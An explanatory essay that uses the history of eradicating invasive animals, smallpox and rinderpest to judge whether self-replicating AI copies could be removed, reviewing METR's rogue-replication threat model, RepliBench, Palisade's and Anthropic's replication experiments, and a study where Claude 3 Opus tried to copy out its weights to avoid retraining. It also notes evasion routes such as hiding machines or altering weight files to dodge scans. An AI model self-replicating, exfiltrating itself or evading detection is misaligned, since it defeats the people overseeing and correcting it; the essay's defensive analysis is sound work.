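# Eradication campaigns against invasive species and diseases as models for removing self-replicating AI

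## What eradication means and when it is possible

Eradication is the permanent removal of every individual of a population from a defined area, after which routine control can stop. Governments, health agencies and conservationists have attempted it for more than a century against viruses, parasites, rats and goats on islands, and insects that attack crops and livestock. More recently, engineers have tried to eradicate computer worms, which are programs that spread by themselves between computers. A similar problem could arise if AI systems copied themselves across many computers without the owners' permission, and these earlier campaigns may help show whether people could remove every copy.

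Air, Reworr, Kotov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that AI agents can already break into computers and copy themselves there. They warn that a population of such agents would have "no single off switch".

An AI system's weights are a file of learned numbers that defines the model. Anyone who has the file can run the model, but the file does nothing without other software. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision, which means copying the weights, the application code and the software environment in which they run. An active copy is running and can make more copies, while a stored copy is a file that does nothing until something starts it. Stored copies of some models are already widespread because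 the developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. An AI replicator is an AI system that sets up further working copies of itself on computers whose owners have not agreed to it.

### Software as a weed

The comparison between runaway software and invasive species goes back at least to 2018, when the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2018* described "AI weeds", low-level algorithms that slowly choke off the internet. Joelle Jenny, who contributed the scenario, explained it in the World Economic Forum's *AI weeds*. In her scenario, programmers give general-purpose algorithms the freedom to work across many systems, then the ability to hide from antivirus software, copy themselves and rewrite their own routines. Each step looks harmless, but together they produce a population that varies and evolves. Jenny wrote that the weeds would occupy spaces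 "from which we cannot extirpate them". She gave no argument for this claim, which is the part of the scenario most relevant to the history of eradication.

Others have since borrowed from biology. *Python Hunting*, by the lawyers Stone and Stone, looks to the laws and eradication programmes against Burmese pythons in the Florida Everglades for lessons about abandoned AI-controlled objects such as delivery robots. Delivery robots do not reproduce, so the parallel is with owners abandoning pet snakes more than with the snakes' descendants. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment determines which ones do. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in July in *Domesticated, not feral*, while *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, on the blog prior probability,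 treats the dispute as open. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecological models, and *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea of a population threshold to collaborating agents.

### Control, elimination, eradication, extinction

Most of the vocabulary for removal comes from public health. In March 1997, specialists met at the Dahlem Workshop to discuss the science of disease eradication. Dowdle (1998) set out the resulting scale in *The principles of disease elimination and eradication*.

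| Term | Meaning for a disease | Must measures continue? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Deliberate efforts bring illness or deaths down to a locally acceptable level | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | Nobody in a defined area falls ill | Yes | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infection | Nobody in a defined area carries the infection | Yes, to stop it returning | Measles, polio |
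| Eradication | Nobody anywhere carries the infection, permanently | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | No | None |

"Elimination" without further qualification usually means zero infections in one region while the disease persists elsewhere. The difference between eradication and extinction matters for software. Smallpox is eradicated but not extinct, because laboratories still hold the virus. Defenders might similarly shut down every active copy of an AI replicator while its weights remained on a disk somewhere, and the eradication would last only as long as nobody ran the file.

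Ecologists apply the term eradication to smaller areas than epidemiologists do, but they are stricter about time. *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* (Bomford and O'Brien, 2020) counts a campaign as eradication only if it has a fixed end date and permanently clears the chosen area of every wild population. It classes a campaign without an end date as continuing control. Hunters who clear an island of goats have therefore eradicated them, even if the mainland is full of goats, whereas a country that clears itself of measles has only eliminated it. The two usages agree when the defined area for a disease is the whole world. Invasion biologists also speak of containment, which means keeping a population inside a boundary or slowing its spread without trying to remove all of it.

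### The reproduction number

Whether a population shrinks depends on how many successors each individual leaves. Let *b* be the average number of new individuals that one individual produces per unit of time, and *T* the average time before something removes it. The reproduction number is

R = b × T

and the population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below.

Suppose an active copy of an AI replicator sets up one new copy every two days, so *b* is 0.5 per day. If defenders need four days on average to find a copy and shut it down, R is 2 and each generation is twice the size of the one before. If they cut that average to a day and a half, R is 0.75. A thousand copies then produce 750, those produce about 560, and after 25 generations the expected number is below one. The break-even point is *T* = 1/*b*, which is two days here.

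Each copy makes *b* new copies a day and disappears at a rate of 1/*T* a day, so a population of *N* copies changes by (*b* − 1/*T*) × *N* a day. The population shrinks exactly when R is below 1.

Interventions differ in which part of the formula they change. Shooting a goat or wiping a server shortens *T*. Vaccination mostly lowers *b*, since an infected person meets fewer people who can catch the disease.

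Both numbers change during a campaign. Suppose defenders find each copy in a day and a half when there are thousands, but need three days when only a few dozen are left on obscure machines. R rises from 0.75 to 1.5, and the population grows until copies are common enough to find in two days again. It can stay at that level indefinitely, even though defenders remove copies every day. Bomford and O'Brien quote the ecologist Graeme Caughley, who wrote in 1977 that most attempts to eliminate animal populations had become "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting". Stored copies are a separate difficulty. Their *b* is zero until someone starts them, so R for the active population can be well below 1 while stored copies remain.

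### Conditions for removing animals

Bomford and O'Brien, two Australian government scientists, published six conditions for eradication in 1995. Their fuller explanation, in a manuscript from about the same time that went online much later, divides them into two groups. Eradication can succeed only if:

1. people remove individuals faster than the population replaces them, at every density;
2. no individuals arrive from outside;
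3. every individual that can reproduce is at risk of removal.

It is a better choice than continuing control only if, in addition:

4. people can detect the target at low density;
5. a discounted comparison of benefits and costs favours eradication;
6. society and its laws allow the campaign.

An eradication campaign must remove pests faster than they are replaced, and pests under attack breed quickly. The culled populations that Bomford and O'Brien cite grew by 20% a year for feral horses, 75% for goats and 86% for pigs. At 75%, a yearly cull after the breeding season has to take about 43% of the goats to keep the number level. Survivors also have more to eat, so they can breed faster. On Raoul Island, a New Zealand island of under 3,000 hectares, removing the goats took 12 years. During that time the remaining animals learned to avoid hunters and dogs, the vegetation recovered, and the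 better-fed goats doubled their birth rate. In the formula, *b* had doubled, so *T* had to halve to leave R unchanged. Finding and removing the last goat took 1,000 hunter-days, and the last five cost $10,000 each.

Removing animals faster than they breed matters most in a long campaign. A single overwhelming strike can avoid some of this problem. Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute that restates the conditions for eradication as seven rules, notes that one aerial drop of poison bait can remove some rodent populations, while hoofed animals usually need a series of attacks with changing methods.

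Arrivals from outside can undo a complete success. California counted 27 successful eradications of insect species, but 15 of them were of the same species, the oriental fruit fly. In Yathong Nature Reserve in New South Wales, rangers baited foxes on 20,400 hectares for an initial $18,000, excluding research, and then faced a cost of about $16,000 a year for baiting around the edges to keep new foxes out. Eradication is attractive largely because the spending ends, but at Yathong it had to continue. People can also bring animals in. Recreational hunters are believed to have released goats in Australia so they could hunt them.

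Eradication requires that every breeding individual be at risk, including the unusual ones. A trap need not catch every animal every night, but if some animals inherit a fear of traps, trapping alone leaves them to found the next population. Wildlife managers cleared possums from New Zealand's Kapiti Island by combining traps, poison and trained dogs, so that an animal that avoided one method was still exposed to another.

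Hunters need to detect animals at low density both to find those that remain and to know when to stop. Bomford and O'Brien accept an index, such as tracks per kilometre, instead of a full count, provided it still responds when numbers are close to zero and reads zero only when the population is zero. The second condition is hard to meet, because a survey may find no tracks when a few animals remain.

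Their economic condition is less familiar, and it can rule out a campaign that would otherwise work. They take a hypothetical pest whose removal costs $16 per hectare a year for ten years and brings benefits of $8 per hectare a year forever. With no discounting, the benefits catch up with the costs within 30 years. At a discount rate of 10%, they never do, because an endless income of $8 a year is worth $80 today, while ten yearly payments of $16 are worth about $98. The right discount rate is disputed, particularly for things without a market price, such as an endangered species. The same would presumably apply to the harm a replicating AI might do, which nobody can yet estimate in dollars per year.

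Public opposition has stopped some campaigns. When the United States Navy tried to shoot the feral goats on San Clemente Island from helicopters, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued, and the Navy had to fall back on non-lethal methods that did not work. People may also want to keep a pest because they profit from it, as with Australia's feral pigs, whose meat was a lucrative export. Some advocates argue that eradication should be the official goal even where it is unachievable, because effort declines without that goal. Bomford and O'Brien reject this argument because it ignores the cost of the effort. They applied their conditions for eradication to goats and rabbits across the Australian mainland, and neither species qualified.

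### Conditions for diseases

The Dahlem participants thought three indicators mattered most in judging whether a disease can be eradicated. First, an effective tool must exist to interrupt transmission. Second, there must be a practical test for infections capable of spreading, simple enough for poorly equipped laboratories everywhere. Third, the agent must depend on humans, so that it cannot persist in another vertebrate or multiply in the environment. A place where the agent can survive out of the campaign's reach is called a reservoir. Dowdle adds that a reservoir is not an absolute barrier if people have a tool that works on it too.

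The disease criteria are similar to the animal criteria, though the wording differs. A tool that interrupts transmission gets R below 1, a good test makes the target detectable when it is rare, and a reservoir is both a source of immigrants and a group not put at risk. This agreement gives the criteria some support, but it is not independent confirmation, because Bomford and O'Brien drew partly on a 1980 study of attempts to eradicate human diseases.

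In 1993 the International Task Force for Disease Eradication reviewed more than 80 candidate diseases and judged only six eradicable. Eliminating a disease in one country does not show that it can be eradicated worldwide, because a tool that works where sanitation and clinics are good may fail elsewhere. Dowdle also stresses that campaigns need political commitment from beginning to end and are vulnerable to war.

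### The record

Two diseases have been eradicated worldwide: smallpox and rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle and other hoofed animals. PestSmart's *Eradications of vertebrate pests in Australia* (2020) calls the eradication of rinderpest probably the most remarkable success of all. Campaigns to eradicate yellow fever, yaws and malaria worldwide failed and ended. People have tried to eradicate vertebrates from islands at least 1,300 times, beginning with the successful removal of goats from Norfolk Island in 1857. The notorious failure against insects is the American campaign against the imported fire ant, which the biologist E. O. Wilson called "the Vietnam of entomology". It cost more than $200 million, spread insecticides that harmed native ants and people, and left the ant in place across the southern states. *Red Imported Fire Ant in Australia* (Wylie, 2016) reports that Australia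 had eradicated four separate incursions of the same ant, although the main population around Brisbane had survived 15 years of effort.

Judging by the Australian ants, the extent of an invasion seems to matter as much as the species, so it helps to start early. In 1999 surveyors found black-striped mussels in a Darwin marina within six months of their arrival. Nine days later the authorities had closed the marina and were treating it with 160 tonnes of bleach and 54 tonnes of copper sulphate. The treatment killed everything living in the marina, including the mussels.

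How fast a species spreads may matter more to eradication than how fast it breeds. Bomford and O'Brien report a comparison by the ecologist Michael Usher of three mammals that had gone wild in Britain. Muskrats and coypus, two semi-aquatic rodents, breed fast but move little, and campaigns removed both. Mink breed much more slowly but travel further, and the campaign against them failed. Three species in one country are thin evidence, but if the pattern holds more widely, self-replicating AI would be hard to remove because software can cross the world in minutes.

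## What is known about AI systems that copy themselves

A self-replicating AI could spread around the world quickly, but it could not run everywhere it reached, because each active copy needs a computer, or a group of computers, with enough memory and computing power for a large model.

### What an active copy needs

An active copy needs the model's weights, software to run them, computing power, and a network connection to spread through. If it rents computers instead of breaking into them, it also needs money. Defenders can cut off some of these more easily than others.

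Model weights vary greatly in size. Those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, take up about 119 GB, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a May 2026 study by the AI safety group Palisade Research. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a small Google model at home from a 768 MB file. Nobody can recall weights that are already public, though a company can guard those it keeps private. A replicator might not have to transfer its own weights, because in some of Palisade's runs the agents downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public library of models, without anyone suggesting it.

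Some agents could spread without copying any model weights. The Alignment Forum post *Personality self replicators* considers agents built with frameworks such as OpenClaw, whose defining text files total about 50 KB. An agent like this can copy its files and keep using a model hosted by someone else. It would be very easy to move, but it would depend on the host, which could cut off every copy at once if it could identify which customers were copies.

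Computing power is the tightest constraint for copies that carry their own weights. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B runs on two H100 data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), which rent for $5 to $8 an hour in total. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, an older GPU, at $1 to $2 an hour, so a rented copy would have to earn roughly $24 to $48 a day to cover its rent. Cloud companies can switch off machines that they own, but not a computer in somebody's house.

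If a copy's weights are on the machine it runs on, cutting the network connection leaves it running but stops it from reaching new machines. In the notation of the previous section, *b* falls to zero while *T* stays the same. Internet providers could disconnect infected household devices, and Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026) lists such quarantines among the defences that the AI company Anthropic has proposed.

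### METR's account of a rogue population

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, described how a replicating population might establish itself in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). In this scenario, a capable model first gets beyond its developer's control because the developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or the model copies itself to outside computers. Agents running on that model then earn money, for instance by online fraud, and spend it on computing power for more agents. As their numbers grow, they spread across many hidden groups of machines so that no single raid can stop them. The population is large enough to do serious damage only at the end of this sequence.

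METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale growth. It also thought that authorities would have trouble shutting the population down, since agents that used known anonymity tools competently could probably hide most of their machines. That conclusion depends heavily on the agents' competence. METR was reasoning about agents that did not exist in 2024, and an agent would need far more skill to hide for months than to copy itself once.

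Task length gives a rough measure of that gap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR's estimate that autonomous replication would require an AI to handle tasks that take weeks, whereas GPT-5, released in August 2025, succeeded half the time on software tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Palisade's study cites METR for a doubling in task length roughly every four months. At that rate, AI would succeed half the time on tasks that take a 40-hour working week around the end of 2026, and on tasks that take a working month about eight months later. This is only an extrapolation, and an agent that fails half of its important tasks may not stay hidden for long.

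### Testing the parts separately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, divided the problem into parts that it could test. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, covers four abilities:

- obtaining the model's weights from a controlled environment;
- deploying the model onto new computers;
- obtaining money or computing power;
- keeping hold of those computers and evading human control for long periods.

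The benchmark has 20 families of tasks. In one, the agent has to sign up for a cloud account, including simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to fake an identity document and a matching selfie. A third tests whether the agent can set up a copy of itself that then sets up another copy.

The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. AISI counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts worked, so a model with only a 7% chance of success on each attempt would pass the task about half the time, if the attempts are independent. Models did well at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed the identity check completely and struggled to get past realistic protections on weights or to set up copies that kept running. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the benchmark, concluded that the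 models "do not currently pose a credible threat of self-replication".

This conclusion was reasonable, because a model that cannot do every necessary part of a task probably cannot do the whole. Success on each part separately would not have shown that a model could do them in sequence. The scores may have understated the models' abilities, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not begun, and some noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to go on.

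Success rates on AISI's self-replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025. AISI cautions that it has seen these gains only in controlled, simplified environments, so the 60% figure is not the chance that a model would replicate on the open internet.

AISI also found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, but other researchers have provoked such attempts. Palisade's study cites two examples. In work by Zhang and colleagues (2025), more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they controlled a group of machines and came under operational pressure. In a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after the researchers trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to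 comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%.

It is hard to know how often situations like these would arise in ordinary use. But a model's tendency to copy itself may hardly matter to someone trying to remove a replicator, because a person could launch one deliberately, as people already do with computer worms.

### Copying from server to server

Palisade's researchers tested the whole sequence by giving an agent one prompt and a target server that they had deliberately made vulnerable. An attempt counted as a success if a copy of a model ended up running on the target and answering requests. The rates below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

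| Attacking model | Release | Model installed on the target | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | not given | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
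| Qwen3.6-27B | not given | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is the rate at which it installed a different model rather than itself, because its own weights are on its developer's servers, out of the agent's reach. The 33% for Qwen3.6-27B is more relevant to removal because that model copied itself and anybody can download it. Its rate drops to 27% if refusals count as failures.

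In a separate run, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada and then left it alone. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the copy in Finland made a third in India. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes in total, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was still working and could have continued.

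These figures allow a crude estimate of *b*. Suppose an active copy makes one attempt an hour and a third of its attempts succeed. It would then produce eight new copies a day, and defenders would have to remove each copy within three hours on average to bring R down to 1. Palisade cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If removal took that long, R would be 80.

Real growth would be much slower than this, because the experiment gave the agent the address of a target with a suitable GPU, a simple flaw and no working defences. Palisade thinks finding such machines would probably be the main bottleneck, since only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that even moderate monitoring in a real company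 would make the results look far less alarming. His criticism applies more to the success rates than to the copying itself. The experiment leaves little doubt that an agent can install a working model on a machine with a large enough GPU once it controls that machine.

### Copying between household devices

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published a study of whether replicators could run on cheap household electronics instead of in data centres. Botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices, already run on such electronics. The most detailed account of the study is Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, which describes several separate experiments that are easy to confuse with one another.

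In one experiment, the researchers split Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with 26 billion parameters (learned numbers), across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 1,400 an hour. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. In another experiment, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up the software for running a model on eight of nine types of hardware.

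The spreading experiment used eight simulated Android devices on Google's cloud. GLM-5.2, a very large open-weight model running on a separate server, installed a working copy of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other. GLM-5.2's own weights exceed 1 TB, which would fill the memory of about 250 TV boxes with 4 GB each. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it, even though the smaller ones could ask a larger model for help. The researchers left out a normal security check on the devices, so they treat the results as an upper bound, according to Saxton, who also quotes their conclusion that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

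So only models too large for the devices could do the job. Anthropic expects this to change, and projects that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, according to the Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The projection relies on an index of general ability and assumes that a small model with a high enough overall score could also replicate itself. That may be true, but Anthropic had not yet shown it with any small model.

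Anthropic estimated that even a successful replicator would take one to two days to spread to another host on this hardware. The break-even removal time would therefore be the same, which is close to the hypothetical example in the previous section and much longer than the three hours for the servers in Palisade's test. Defenders would have longer to respond, but the owner of a cheap TV box is presumably much less likely than a company to notice an intruder.

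Tom's Hardware doubts that such a population would amount to much. Anthropic had calculated that two million infected devices, about the size of the Kimwolf botnet at its peak, could run some 133,000 instances of the 26-billion-parameter model, but with only the computing power of 40 H100s. Tom's Hardware adds that infecting so many devices would take about 6,300 years of agents' work. The comparison with 40 H100s is a strong argument, but the 6,300-year figure is a weaker one because a growing number of agents would share the work. If every infected host could infect another in 28 hours, one host would become two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days. No household device can yet do this unaided, but the time each infection takes would not by itself keep the population small.

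Other experts also disagreed about how seriously to take the study. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". He did not think running a small model on cheap televisions amounted to a security crisis. The computer scientist Zhengxiong Li was more worried, because a worm that could improvise might take over devices the worm's makers had never planned for. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, considers the threat "less novel than it seems".

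Martin is right about what Anthropic demonstrated in October 2026, and that is compatible with Li's concern about what happens if the models improve. Anthropic sells AI models and stood to benefit from the attention, but its published results include the failures that its critics rely on.

### How visible the copies would be

Moving model weights creates a lot of network traffic. Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because of its size, and Tom's Hardware makes the same point about models split across many devices. Palisade is less confident. Its agents left traces, such as large transfers and unusual GPU activity, but they moved the files in several ways and set up each copy differently. Detection would also depend on where a copy was running, because companies that work with AI move large models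 every day. A hundred gigabytes arriving at a small firm's web server should stand out, but the same transfer inside an AI company probably would not.

Hintze also observes that copying a weight file produces an exact duplicate, so a population that spreads this way cannot evolve through changes in its weights. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts that copies better at evading detection will displace the others. That would require the copies to differ in some way that they passed on. The differences might lie in the instructions and software around the weights, or arise when a copy retrains its successor. Hintze did not test such retraining.

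Identical weights might help defenders, since a scanner could look for one known file. A replicator could evade a scan for an exact match by changing the file slightly, for example by storing the weights at lower precision. If the replicator uses a popular open-weight model, thousands of legitimate users have the same file, so finding it on a machine would not show that a replicator had put it there.

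## Finding and isolating cases: smallpox

Smallpox was much easier to identify than a copied AI model, because patients developed a rash that villagers could recognise as well as doctors could. The campaign eventually relied on that rash to find cases, but it began by trying to vaccinate nearly everyone.

### The vaccination threshold

Epidemiologists write R0 for the reproduction number in a population where nobody is immune and nobody is trying to stop the disease. If a fraction *p* of people are immune and mix evenly with everyone else, a case that would have infected R0 people infects only R0 × (1 − *p*). This falls below 1 when

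*p* > 1 − 1/R0

An outbreak of a disease with an R0 of 5 dies out once more than 80% of people are immune, even though the rest can still catch it.

CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* reports that the epidemiologists Gani and Leach (2001) estimated that each smallpox patient infects 4 to 6 people, which gives a herd immunity threshold of 75% to 83%. They thought that estimates of 10 to 20 came from atypical outbreaks and that estimates near 2 overlooked existing immunity. For the start of an outbreak, before doctors recognise the disease, they estimated 10 to 12. All these numbers are uncertain for a modern population because researchers must rely largely on studies from before eradication (Ferguson, Keeling and colleagues, *Planning for smallpox outbreaks*, 2003).

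The World Health Organization (WHO) also aimed for 80% coverage when it intensified its global campaign in 1967. But the target had no epidemiological basis, according to *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967–1980*, a chapter of the official history, *Smallpox and its eradication* by Fenner and colleagues (1988). Officials chose it because they thought a well-run campaign could reach it.

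In India, outbreaks continued even where vaccination had apparently reached more than 80% of people, according to *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001). A WHO expert committee responded in 1964 by recommending that campaigns vaccinate everyone, which was hardly possible in India. Meltzer and colleagues suggest that R0 varies with population density. With 80% immunity, each case leads to an average of one new case if R0 is 5, but two if crowding raises R0 to 10. Average coverage can also hide villages or families that the vaccinators missed. Bihar, one of the worst-affected Indian states, had about 61 million people in 1973, so 80% coverage would have left 12 million unprotected, and births would have added more every year.

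### Eastern Nigeria

In December 1966 the American epidemiologist William Foege and his colleagues were in eastern Nigeria, waiting for vehicles and supplies for a mass vaccination campaign, when a missionary told them about smallpox in a small village. They borrowed transport and vaccinated people in the village and along the nearby roads. The outbreak ended within four weeks, after 19 cases. *Western and Central Africa*, another chapter of the history, describes two later outbreaks, of 14 and 5 cases, reported by missionaries who had their own radio network. The team stopped both within three weeks by vaccinating household and village contacts.

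The team expected many more outbreaks in the area. None appeared, even though vaccinators had reached few people away from the roads since 1950. Foege's group then arranged weekly radio reports from clinics and missions, learned that most cases were near the region's northern boundary, and concentrated its work there. By the end of June 1967, transmission appeared to have stopped. Staff had vaccinated 750,000 of the region's 12 million people, or about 6%.

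Other factors besides vaccinating contacts contributed to this success. The team also ran mass campaigns in the places with the most smallpox, and gave 46,500 vaccinations in one week in and around the town of Abakaliki. Most of the region had probably never sustained the disease by itself, since outbreaks usually began near the northern boundary and moved south. Even so, the result suggested that the choice of whom to vaccinate could matter more than the number of people vaccinated.

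In 1968 Foege proposed that the other countries of western and central Africa prioritize finding and containing outbreaks, beginning in September and October, when smallpox was rarest. All agreed except Nigeria, which was in a civil war. Across nine countries, the share of known cases that staff found through active searching rose from 5% in the first half of 1968 to 67% in October. The region's last known case occurred in May 1970. Mass vaccination continued throughout, with 33 million vaccinations in 1969 alone, so it is hard to say how much each method contributed.

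### Surveillance and containment

Foege's method combined surveillance, which means finding cases, with containment around each one. Indian and WHO staff had developed it into a detailed routine by 1975:

1. Somebody reports a person with fever and a rash. A health officer visits immediately and an epidemiologist checks the diagnosis. If they are unsure, they treat it as smallpox.
2. The patient stays at home under guard. The guards vaccinate visitors and record who comes and goes.
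3. Vaccinators list the people living nearby, including the patient's contacts and those whom the contacts might infect, and keep returning until they have vaccinated them all. Other staff trace contacts who have left the area.
4. Investigators look for the person who infected the patient, which often leads them to an outbreak that nobody has reported.
5. Searchers go from house to house in the surrounding villages. They search again two weeks later for people who were infected but not yet ill the first time.

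The third step, which epidemiologists call ring vaccination, extends beyond the patient's own contacts because the vaccine takes time to work. Staff allowed 7 to 12 days for immunity to develop, so some contacts would fall ill anyway. But successive generations of cases were 10 to 14 days apart, so the people around those contacts usually had time to become immune, and a contact who fell ill had few people left to infect.

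Isolation can stop smallpox even without a vaccine if it is fast enough. In a model by Meltzer and colleagues that assumes each case infects three others, isolation alone stopped an outbreak only if health workers removed at least half of the people with symptoms every day. At that rate, someone with symptoms remains among other people for about two days on average. Isolation shortens *T* and vaccination lowers *b*, so a campaign that does both can do each more slowly and still stop the outbreak.

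### The searches in India

India was much harder than eastern Nigeria. *India and the Himalayan Area* describes how health workers began visiting villages there in the autumn of 1973. Each worker carried a picture of a smallpox patient and covered one village a day, questioning village leaders, schoolchildren, people in tea shops and a few households in each part of the village. In the week before the October search, Uttar Pradesh and Bihar had reported 488 cases between them. The searchers found 9,815. They had asked about the previous two months, but eight weeks at the reported rate would have produced only about 3,900 cases. But fewer than 1.5% of villages in either state had an outbreak, so there was still a chance of containing the disease.

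That chance nearly disappeared in 1974, when outbreaks in Bihar multiplied faster than the teams could reach them. The teams were vaccinating only the nearest 20 to 30 houses, and often did it badly. Many residents were away in the fields or at market, some hid from the vaccinators with their children, and others went to visit sick relatives. Travellers from the steel city of Jamshedpur started about 300 outbreaks in 11 Indian states and Nepal. India recorded 188,003 cases that year, more than a quarter of them in May. Bihar's health minister wanted to return to mass vaccination. A doctor told him that when a house caught fire in his village, people put water on that house and not on all the others, and the minister gave the programme one more month.

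Staff then made containment more thorough. From August they listed every resident of the 500 houses around a patient in the countryside, or 1,000 houses in a town. Eventually four guards watched each infected house, two by day and two by night, and staff barricaded the back door if visitors were using it. Beggars with smallpox had been travelling from village to village because they could not afford to stop, so the programme gave their families food and lodging. Some states already offered a reward for reporting an outbreak, but health workers had not told people about the reward because they hoped to claim it themselves. From October the programme paid 50 rupees to the person who reported the outbreak and another 50 to the health worker who received the report.

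Active outbreaks fell from 6,401 at the end of June 1974 to 285 at the end of December. Smallpox normally declined during the summer monsoon, so containment was not the only cause. But the number kept falling through the winter and spring, when the disease usually spread fastest, and India had its last case in May 1975. The programme had aimed to detect 75% of outbreaks within 14 days of the first patient falling ill. It never reached that target, detecting only 67% in that time in the first half of 1975, so containment could evidently succeed without finding every outbreak quickly.

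The work for each outbreak grew as outbreaks became rare. In 1968, health workers in the Indian village of Saiwara used 34 doses of vaccine per case. By 1975, health workers in India were vaccinating everyone within a mile of an outbreak, typically 4,000 to 5,000 people in the countryside and 80,000 in a city, and searching 300 to 600 villages around it. Each operation cost about $2,700. The routine national searches also expanded, from a sample of houses in each village to every house. A national search covered 100 million households and required more than 130,000 workers and about eight tons of paper forms, according to the University of Michigan Library's *India Engages the Pandemic*.

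The smallpox campaign sometimes vaccinated people by force. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* recounts a case from Bihar in 1975 in which health officials and police broke down a family's door at midnight, held the family down and vaccinated them. The article says that such coercion was not common. The pressure to use it was presumably greatest near the end of the campaign, when one hidden patient could start another epidemic.

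### Why the method suited smallpox

Only patients with a rash passed smallpox on, and usually only to people in close contact with them. Anyone could therefore see that an infectious patient was ill. If people had spread the disease without symptoms, searchers would have had no sign to look for.

Smallpox also spread slowly. In an account of mass vaccination and containment, Lane notes that six to eight weeks often passed between the first and last cases in a compound shared by an extended family. This gave vaccinators time to arrive, but it let the disease persist in very small groups. Tribal groups of about 200 people often sustained it for six or more generations of transmission, so searchers could not ignore remote places just because few people lived there.

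A single vaccination gave long-lasting protection, and the vaccine remained stable in tropical heat. Researchers looked for an animal host, particularly among monkeys, and found none. Once the last chain of human infection ended, the virus could not return from a wild population.

### The last cases and the remaining virus

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. The following year the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and infected Janet Parker, who died. HealthDay's *Predicting a Potential Terrorist Threat* (2001) describes the English cases as one death and a limited outbreak. The certificate of eradication, which Fenner and colleagues reproduce at the front of their history, is dated 9 December 1979. The World Health Assembly declared the world free of smallpox in May 1980.

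The campaign was short of money until the end. WHO seldom spent more than $2.4 million a year (in constant dollars) from its regular budget, and depended on donations and the affected countries for the rest. In western and central Africa, eradication cost about 14 cents per inhabitant.

Two laboratories officially keep the virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Koltsovo, Russia. Parker's death showed that stored virus could cause new infections after natural transmission had ended. If an AI replicator's weights were public, nobody would have a complete list of where they were stored.

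### How quickly defenders would have to remove software

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, each new copy in the chain took about 54 minutes to make. If every active copy produced another at that rate, defenders would have to remove copies within 54 minutes on average to bring R below 1. A generation of smallpox took 10 to 14 days, roughly 270 to 370 times as long. Health workers could drive to an outbreak and arrive in time, but people investigating computers one by one would probably be too slow, so much of the detection and removal would have to be automatic.

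The 54-minute figure comes from a run in which every step worked. In the main test, the model from that run succeeded in a third of its attempts, and a larger model had a 9% success rate when its copies attacked a second target. The table gives R for each success rate, assuming 54 minutes per attempt.

| Average time to removal | Every attempt succeeds | One in three succeeds | 9% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
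| 30 minutes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 2 hours | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
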